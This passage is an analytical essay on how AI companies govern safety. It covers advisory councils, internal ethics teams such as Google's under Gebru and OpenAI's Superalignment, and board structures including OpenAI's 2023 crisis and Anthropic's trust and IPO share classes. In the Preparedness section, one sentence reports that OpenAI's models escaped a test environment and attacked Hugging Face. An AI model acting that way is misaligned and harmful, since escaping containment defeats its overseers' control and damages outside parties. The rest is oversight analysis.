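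OpenAI kept working on the feature after the warning, delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The advisers' opposition was only one cause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), some employees also objected, and engineers had trouble filtering out illegal scenarios. Some investors thought the feature would earn too little to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation, and their objection may have been decisive. Eight lawsuits over users' deaths had already made that risk clearer to investors.

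A newer group of advisers has more independence. In September 2026, as OpenAI was preparing to publish a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model, it approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They set up their own body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). According to AGMAI, its nine members are unpaid, offer advice to any AI company and publish their recommendations on the group's own website. The group deals with scholarly standards rather than ethics in general, but it avoids several weaknesses of the older boards.

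Hairer (2026) admitted in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that companies could ignore the group or use it for publicity. He joined partly because mathematicians who refused to tell OpenAI how to do better would find it hard to complain afterwards. Jerome Buzzi replied under the essay that AI companies could easily have hired mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards. Both points seem right. OpenAI could have learned most of the standards from its own staff, but those employees could not have criticised it as freely.

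In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use. It asked companies that continued anyway to publish their prompts, the time each result took and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and to help pay for people to understand the proofs. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, following much of the advice on how to publish but not the request to stop. It disclosed the model's reasoning, estimates of computing use and the number of problems attempted, but left out the prompts and the time spent on individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

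### Binding votes, publication and money

Unlike boards that only advise, Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions to restore or remove individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for it through a trust, which it funded several years in advance, and the trust's company hires the members. In 2023 the board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year. Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions, and they expected most companies to resist creating one.

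A company may accept binding rulings on small matters and still make its largest decisions alone. Meta gave up fairly little by letting its board rule on individual posts, because one post rarely matters to its business. The board's advice on general policy does not bind the company. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. Something similar happened at Axon.

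Binding votes would have made no difference to Google's council, which never voted. They would probably have stopped Axon's pilot, but Axon's plan for schools never came to a vote. To give the board a vote on that plan, Axon would also have had to be legally bound to submit new plans, and it had already ignored a promise to consult. A contract would have given that promise legal force, though Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence for a company that breaks a contract is contractual liability. A binding vote on face recognition in 2019 would have protected the public only while the board existed.

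A binding vote would most clearly have mattered for OpenAI's council. The advisers' objection would have ended the erotic feature, whether or not investors agreed. But OpenAI might never have asked for their opinion if it had been binding. It is also reasonable to object to giving eight experts a veto over what adults may do. Altman wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", and its advisers were not elected either. Schuett and colleagues accept that a powerful ethics board would itself need oversight.

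A right to publish would have helped OpenAI's council more than Axon's board. Axon's advisers already published reports and announced their objections within days, while OpenAI's users learned of the council's warning through the press. Parents could have used that warning while OpenAI was still building the feature. Publication also makes it easier to see which advice a company has ignored. Two days after OpenAI released its mathematical results, the Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes AI in research, pointed out that OpenAI had disregarded the advisory group's opening request, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. That did not undo the release, and publication only restrains a company if somebody with influence over it reads the advice and cares.

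Independent funding would have changed these outcomes least. Schuett and colleagues reasonably worry that a company can influence a board by paying it, but Axon's paid advisers voted against its project and most of them resigned. OpenAI was just as free to ignore the unpaid mathematicians. Independent funding could matter more after a company closes a board. Former members of Axon's board published a report on Taser drones in January 2023, seven months after they left, but they no longer had access to Axon's plans.

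Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop". Edmonton had a legal backstop in Alberta's privacy commissioner, but the police began a trial of facial recognition bodycams without waiting for her review. According to an Edmonton Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*, her office received the police's privacy assessment the afternoon they unveiled the trial, and said the trial might end before it finished its review. The commissioner says the law requires the police to have her response at the trial stage, which they dispute.

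## Ethics and safety staff inside the company

Employees whose job is to look for harm can read the design documents and question the engineers year-round, while outside advisers know only what a company shows them. But the company also sets these employees' pay and can move or dismiss them. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all set up teams of this kind, under names such as ethics, responsible AI or preparedness. Their main tool is internal review, in which staff examine a product, contract or paper before it goes ahead.

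### How a review runs

In more formal reviews, a product team must assess early in development what harm its product might do. If the assessment classifies the product as a "sensitive use", expert reviewers examine it and a committee decides whether to approve it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The few who had worked under such a process mostly liked it, because it caught problems that engineers without the right training would have missed. Most of the others had no ethics process comparable to their companies' privacy and security checks.

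Google filtered research papers in a similar way. From June 2020, its scientists had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of "sensitive topics", including bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry and self-driving vehicles (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'*, a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, 2020). Since the reviewers were lawyers and publicists, the process probably protected Google's reputation at least as much as the public.

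OpenAI's staff test whether a model has reached a threshold for catastrophic risk, such as a certain level of skill at hacking. A group of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The final decision therefore rests with executives who are also responsible for the launch schedule.

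A hypothetical case shows how a reviewer can be overruled. Two weeks before launch, a reviewer finds that a speech-recognition product makes far more errors with one regional accent. Collecting the new recordings needed for a fix would take six weeks. The product manager controls the budget and the launch date, and can launch now and promise a fix later. The reviewer can appeal to a vice president, but the vice president would have to delay a colleague's product over a problem that doesn't yet appear in sales figures.

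### Launch dates, missing numbers and managers

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they got stuck at each of these points. Product teams were usually friendly, but many asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when a serious change meant missing the deadline. One former employee recalled teams saying they had no time because they had to launch. Safety testers face the same pressure. Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, one of the company's main models, before its release.

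Technology companies also judge teams by a few headline measures, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff need numbers of their own to argue against them. One interviewee had interned at a company that earned money from users' attention. His job was to show that the platform would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence strong enough to do that. A drop in use shows up within days, while the harm may appear years later and outside the company.

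Engineers also wanted a target. When one interviewee recommended software that measures how well a model works for different groups of people, the engineers asked him whether 80% or 85% was good enough. He had no answer because neither the law nor research gave one. Several interviewees wanted regulation partly because a legal standard would provide that target. Fines would also give executives a reason to care, though some interviewees feared rules that fitted every company badly.

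Managers can also choose not to consult ethics staff. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the business several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Another interviewee said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

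Some staff got round this by changing their vocabulary. One said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product instead. That works when the harm is also a defect, as with the accent in the invented case. It does not help someone who thinks the company should not build the product at all, and several interviewees had seen cases where the right answer was not to use AI. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with 26 people who do this work, similarly concluded that appeals to regulation and product quality got results but left little room for objections on other grounds.

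Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies mostly acted on fairness when outside pressure forced them to. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics across several departments of a technology company. They warned that Silicon Valley's older beliefs in markets, merit and technical fixes could absorb the commitment to ethics. A company with those beliefs will tend to treat an ethical problem as one that a better tool can solve.

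Ordinary engineers also struggle to act on their ethical concerns. *It's About Power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people who make software and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and those who tried to act often could not, because they feared for their jobs or their employer rewarded something else. *Power and Play* (2024), which Widder also worked on, had three corporate teams and one group of activists play a game meant to start wide-ranging discussions of AI ethics, and found that the game was unlikely to change what happened at work.

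Ali and colleagues found that staff from marginalised groups felt more obliged to raise concerns and ran greater risks when they did. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, found that women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others.

All of this evidence comes from what staff say about their own work. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for 25 interviews, and many refused because of secrecy agreements or legal advice. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or those with the worst experiences may have been unable to talk. None of these studies compares products that ethics staff reviewed with products they did not review, so the studies are better evidence of why reviewers lose disputes than of how often they do.

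### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

In the best-documented dispute over internal review, Google told Timnit Gebru in November 2020 to withdraw a paper that she, several Google colleagues and outside researchers had submitted to a conference. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team of 12 at Google that studied the ethics of AI. The paper was about large language models, the kind of program that now runs chatbots and that Google already used in parts of its search engine. Gebru and her co-authors argued that these models pick up racial bias from the text they learn from, and that training them harms the environment.

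Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published emails from both sides in full. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, had sent it to more than 30 researchers, and had heard nothing from those teams in two months except requests for updates. Then, she wrote, a senior manager called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and gave her about a week to retract it. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but Google would not tell her who had made them. She sent a detailed reply and got no answer.

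Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. Somebody had approved it without waiting for the reviewers, who then found that it left out newer research on making large models more efficient and less biased. Dean later said that the paper cited an environmental figure "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the outside study that the figure came from.

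Dean's complaints about short notice and missing research may be fair. But conference reviewers routinely point out missing research, and authors respond by revising the paper. Google's order to withdraw left the authors no chance to do that, and Gebru could hardly answer objections she was not allowed to read. Even if the paper had the faults Dean described, the review was a poor way to find and fix them.

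The two sides also disagreed about whether Gebru resigned. Google had offered to let her take her name off the paper instead of retracting it, and she agreed on certain conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed it and what they had said. According to Vice, she proposed to negotiate a leaving date if Google refused. Google refused, said it accepted her resignation, and immediately cut off her access to its systems. It also objected to an angry email she had sent to a staff mailing list, calling the email inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager.

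Gebru had offered to leave, which gives Google's version some basis. But her offer was to leave on a later, agreed date, and Google ended her employment immediately and gave her email as a reason, which is much closer to a dismissal. Fortune (2020) reported that an open letter supporting her gathered more than 2,200 signatures from Google employees within about a week. By February 2021, nearly 2,700 had signed.

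Google fired Mitchell that month. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported that Google had locked her out of her email in January after she searched company correspondence for evidence that it had discriminated against Gebru. Google accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Many companies would discipline an employee for moving files this way. But Google was judging a case in which the files might have shown its own misconduct, and it finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure without publishing the findings.

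Other researchers at Google had dealt with the same reviewers. A manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study of recommendation software. A draft had warned that such systems can spread disinformation and unfair results, but the published version said they can promote accurate information and fairness, and did not name YouTube. Google's lawyers had the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks" in a paper showing that language models can reveal personal data from their training text. Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, called the edits "deeply insidious" in an email to hundreds of colleagues. Google replied that it had only corrected legal terms.

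Google let researchers publish that paper with its main finding intact, and its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. The review mostly changed the paper's tone, removed mentions of Google's products and dropped legal conclusions. Those changes still matter, because regulators read such papers when they write rules on AI.

After the inquiry, Google said that its human resources staff would review sensitive departures, that it would more than double its employee retention staff, and that it would consider diversity work when appraising vice presidents. It put Marian Croak, one of its few Black vice presidents, in charge of ten teams studying subjects such as racial bias in algorithms. For research papers, it began testing a questionnaire to flag risky projects, and executives promised that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics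 review "is and was confusing" and asked a senior researcher to clarify the rules, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021).

A questionnaire would tell authors early whether Google wanted to vet a paper, sparing them a surprise like Gebru's. It would not by itself let them see the reviewers' objections or appeal to someone outside the management line, as Gebru had asked to do. Despite Google's order to withdraw her paper, a version appeared online in January 2021 without the company's name. It listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author because Google had made Mitchell remove her real name.

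### Teams that companies closed

Google kept its ethics team but lost the team's leaders, while other companies closed whole teams. Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and worked with designers and engineers to apply the company's AI principles to products. A reorganisation in 2022 had already moved most of them elsewhere. Microsoft said it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules, and had assigned more people to the subject in its product groups.

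Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group that builds its generative AI products, which produce text and images, and others moved to the group that runs the computing infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support that work in their new posts.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out how people could control future AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The company wrote that it had no solution to this problem and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the use of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Safety researchers need a lot of it because they test their methods on large models.

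Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team, it never received anything near this amount. Leadership gave the team a small share in the quarterly budget. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, which any OpenAI researcher could do, executives routinely refused. The team published one notable paper, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the lack of chips held up more ambitious work.

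One source pointed out that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. At an even pace, the team should have received roughly a fifth of the promised total in its ten months. If OpenAI had meant to deliver most of it later, it could have claimed in May 2024 that it was not yet behind. But it then dissolved the team, so a promise it could keep postponing was of little use to them.

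The reason the chips did not arrive is less certain. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. One source said the shortage had existed since the team began. Sutskever and the other co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it would move them to other teams. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones.

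OpenAI later closed two more teams. In October 2024 it closed AGI Readiness, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. In early 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, which it had created in September 2024 to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. The team's seven members moved to other jobs, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left OpenAI by August.

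In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. This reportedly happened at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI did not dispute that separate senior staff now handled the separate risks. The disagreement is mostly about whether people who work in different groups and report to one executive are still a team. The former head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving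 AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

### Reorganisation or abandonment

There is a reasonable case for spreading such staff across a company. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about their employers' ethics teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team. Interviewees also did their best work when they joined a project at the design stage, which is easier for someone who already sits with the engineers.

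A reviewer inside a product group often answers to the manager whose launch the review might delay. Frequent reshuffles also do harm, because ethics staff with no formal power depend on people who trust them and lose those people when a company rearranges its teams. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried.

To tell whether a company has reorganised its ethics and safety work or abandoned it, it would help to know how many people and chips the work had before the change and a year after it, whether the staff still do the same job, who can now hold back a product, and whether anyone has used that power. Companies publish almost none of this, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and on what departing staff say.

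From what is known, Microsoft appears to have partly abandoned its ethics work, because it dismissed the people who had taken its principles to designers, though it kept the office that writes the rules. Meta kept its ethics staff but put most of them under the managers whose products they would have reviewed. It is hard to say more without knowing what those people worked on a year later.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case of a company giving up a safety programme that it had promised to fund. Executives were refusing the team's requests for chips months before they closed it, and Altman and Brockman's statement favoured a different kind of research. OpenAI went on working on safety, but around half of its safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune, so fewer people remained to continue the team's work elsewhere in the company.

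Preparedness is the most likely to have been a real reorganisation, since OpenAI has named an executive and kept specialists on each risk. But it may no longer have anyone whose job is to look at the risks together. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving itself might alarm neither specialist, yet be dangerous because it has both abilities. The Safety Advisory Group could catch this if it sees all the results and leadership listens to it.

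OpenAI also has less freedom to drop the work than it had in 2024. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, ties its risk assessments to Californian and European law, and those legal duties apply whichever team does the testing.

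## Boards with legal power over the company

A company's directors, unlike its safety staff or an advisory board, can overrule or dismiss its executives and block a sale or a launch. But shareholders normally elect the directors, and most shareholders want the company to make money. Some founders of AI developers have therefore tried to give the deciding votes to people who would gain nothing from a launch.

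Company law offers several ways to give a board legal power over a company. A charity can control the company that does the commercial work. A trust can hold a special share that carries the right to elect directors but no right to profits. A company's charter can also reserve certain decisions for a named body. Courts can enforce these arrangements, unlike Axon's promise to consult its ethics board. But whoever can amend the charter under its own rules can take the power back.

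### DeepMind's talks with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoping to build AI with the full range of human abilities. When they sold the company to Google in January 2014, Google promised to set up a board to oversee the technology's safety. According to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis, the board's only known meeting took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Four months later, Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google. Few outsiders understood the technology well enough to oversee it, and some who did had their own plans for it.

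DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make them more independent. According to Mallaby, they wanted a board with three seats for DeepMind insiders, three for appointees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and three for outsiders. A majority would have required five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have decided anything alone. If they disagreed, any two outsiders could have settled the matter by siding with one of them.

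Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021. Alphabet would have given up control of a company whose losses it was covering, which came to £477 million in 2019 alone. The founders had little to bargain with by the time of the talks. They could have resigned, but Google would have kept the research, and they would have needed another backer with as much money and as many chips. Their best chance had been before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures, but they accepted a promise without settling how the board would work.

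Most of what the public knows about these talks comes from interviews. 1843's *DeepMind and Google* drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, and Hassabis declined to speak to the magazine. Mallaby did interview him at length, so Mallaby's book probably reflects Hassabis's view of events more than Google's.

Hassabis later came to believe that trust between the people in charge matters more than formal structure, according to Mallaby. His own career partly supports this. In 2023 Google merged its other main AI laboratory with DeepMind and put him in charge, which gave him more influence over Google's models than a seat on a nine-member board would have. But trust depends on who is in charge. Larry Page, who ran Google when it bought DeepMind, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in 2019, and the next change could go worse for Hassabis. People outside Google also have no way to check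 what that trust achieves. Three outside directors might have had a say in whether Google's contract with the Pentagon covered DeepMind's work.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders got the legal power that DeepMind's founders wanted. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's directors controlled the new company, which advised investors in its agreement with them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested billions of dollars without getting a seat on the board, and no shareholder could outvote or replace the directors.

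In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave the public no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

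Within three days, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new laboratory and promised jobs to any OpenAI staff who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

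### Why the directors gave way

The directors had struggled to find out what was happening in the company they controlled. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. A part-time director who suspects the chief executive of withholding information has to get the facts from people who work for him. The four directors kept their plan secret so that Altman could not organise against it, but this also left nobody at OpenAI ready to defend it.

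Money was one reason so many OpenAI staff sided with Altman. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the deal in doubt. But many also admired him, the board had not explained itself, and anyone who refused to sign a letter with 700 names on it would have stood out. The signatures alone don't show how much each motive mattered.

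Microsoft's offer to hire the staff weakened the board's position most, because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers. The staff could have continued nearly the same work there, without a nonprofit in charge. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They may have been legally right, but if they had held out, they would have kept control of a company with almost no staff while its former employees built the same models for Microsoft.

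Legal power over a company therefore works only if its holder knows enough to use it, has enough staff support, and can accept the outcome if the other side refuses to give in. OpenAI's board met none of these conditions, although it had the strongest legal power any AI developer had given its overseers.

The directors were partly to blame for this. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. If the board had prepared its reasons and a willing successor, it might have kept more of the staff, though it would still have faced Microsoft's offer. The staff also arguably did the public a service, since four people had tried to upend a major company without saying why.

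### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI's next directors created a smaller power that is easier to use. In May 2024 they set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left the committee that September, and it became a group of outside directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee reviews major models before release and can delay a launch until the company deals with its concerns. Few employees would threaten to resign over a month's delay, so the committee could use this power without putting the whole company at risk.

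In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The change ended the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and replace the corporation's directors. Microsoft got about 27%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, let the plan go ahead with conditions. The corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security, and the safety committee remains part of the foundation.

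The foundation's control was weaker than it looked, because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began. Directors who approve a launch at the corporation are unlikely to block it at the foundation. Since September 2026 the foundation's board has had at least one open critic of the industry, Paul Christiano. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

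In February 2024 Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity". He asked the court to remove both men, reverse the restructuring and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no commitment that it would remain a nonprofit, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it.

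On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, decided after about 90 minutes that Musk had sued too late, because he had known of the conduct by 2021. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, and Musk said he would appeal. So the trial did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had wrongly enriched themselves at the nonprofit's expense. Musk was also poorly placed to represent the nonprofit's interests, since he owned a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. Attorneys general usually enforce a charity's purpose, and here they had already accepted the new structure.

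### Public benefit corporations in practice

The laws that created public benefit corporations date from the early 2010s. Thousands of American companies now have this status or a close equivalent, including the clothing company Patagonia, but fewer than two dozen are publicly traded, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Musk's xAI started as one but later gave up the status.

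Public benefit corporation status mostly protects directors who already want to put a public purpose ahead of profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth. Even if the directors had believed he would run a public forum badly, Gadinis said, refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public and refused the offer.

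The law does little to stop directors who want to approve a company's plans. A Delaware public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, has to report to shareholders on its purpose only every two years and need not publish the report. Shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and purpose, but Delaware law gives outsiders no such right, even if the company's products harm them. The purpose can also be vague. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A company could cite that purpose to justify delaying a model because it is dangerous or releasing it because it might help to cure diseases.

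### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, added a Long-Term Benefit Trust to their public benefit corporation. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The share of board seats it elects grew over time and as the company raised money. Anthropic describes the trust as five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who have no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

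The trust has less direct power than OpenAI's nonprofit board had in 2023. Shortly after Altman's dismissal, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President". It can only choose directors, who could then vote to remove either executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic consulted on the design, said that the founders wanted stability, though she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen there. Having to act through directors should slow a dispute down, giving both sides time to explain themselves to the staff and the chief executive time to organise support.

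From the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The designers called this a failsafe in case the trustees acted badly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that investors could disable the body meant to restrain them. Both arguments have force, because nobody elected the trustees either. Outsiders needed to know how large the majority had to be, but the trust agreement was still secret in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

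The trust was also slow to use its powers. According to Anthropic, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board in April 2026, giving its appointees four of the seven seats. Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. As loops pointed out, this left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, deciding ties. The trust therefore went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to.

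### What the 2026 filing changed

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it began trading on 19 November. Its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before such a sale, set out five classes of share. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe them as follows.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Right to profits |
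|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One vote per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

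The founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share. It keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic sells, so investors cannot vote the founders out or force a sale of the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if the founders cannot agree, the votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic told investors its decisions could conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

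Abolishing the trust has also become harder for shareholders. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026), it now takes the consent of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, so any one founder can block it. But the terms protect the trustees much better against investors than against the founders, who run the company and whose decisions the trust is supposed to check.

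The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than "four of seven" suggests. The trust elects three directors freely, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which expected the founders to control the committee. Stock-exchange rules usually require independent directors on such committees. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most board seats, and the company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The exemption therefore helps a founder limit the trust's choice of the seventh director.

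Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, complained that this structure "keeps full power in the hands of the seven founders" and gives public shareholders no way to put pressure on Anthropic. "Full power" is an exaggeration, given the trust, but he is right about shareholders. A pension fund would have equally little influence whether it wanted Anthropic to be more careful or less.

### A dispute over a dangerous model

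Suppose the three directors the trust chose freely want to delay a new model for two months of extra testing, and the founders' three directors want to release it. The seventh director then has the deciding vote. If that director votes for the delay, the model waits unless all seven founders and most voting shareholders agree to abolish the trust. If the director votes for release, the trust cannot remove them without the committee's consent. The trust therefore gets its way only if a director acceptable to the founders agrees with it. This limits the trust's power, but an independent-minded seventh director could still vote against the founders, and the founders might disagree among themselves.

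The trust's directors would first need to understand the danger. Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the company's board has a safety and risk committee. But in October 2026 the committee's members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither has built AI models, so they would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them that a test result was alarming. They might find out sooner than OpenAI's directors did, because asking about such risks is their committee's job.

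Staff support is harder to predict. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its shares after the sale, or about $44 million each on average, so they would lose a lot of money if a delay lowered the share price. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, warned in NPR's report that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee". But many people joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and some of them publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned. Anthropic's staff are more likely than OpenAI's were in 2023 to side with directors who gave a specific safety reason.

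Anthropic could also survive a two-month delay, so its directors could hold to it. If they decided the company should stop building more powerful models altogether, they would face nearly the same choice as OpenAI's board. Rivals would compete to hire the staff, and revenue would fall behind the cost of the chips. Even if the directors won every vote, other companies could still build those models.

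## Published safety commitments and calls to slow down together

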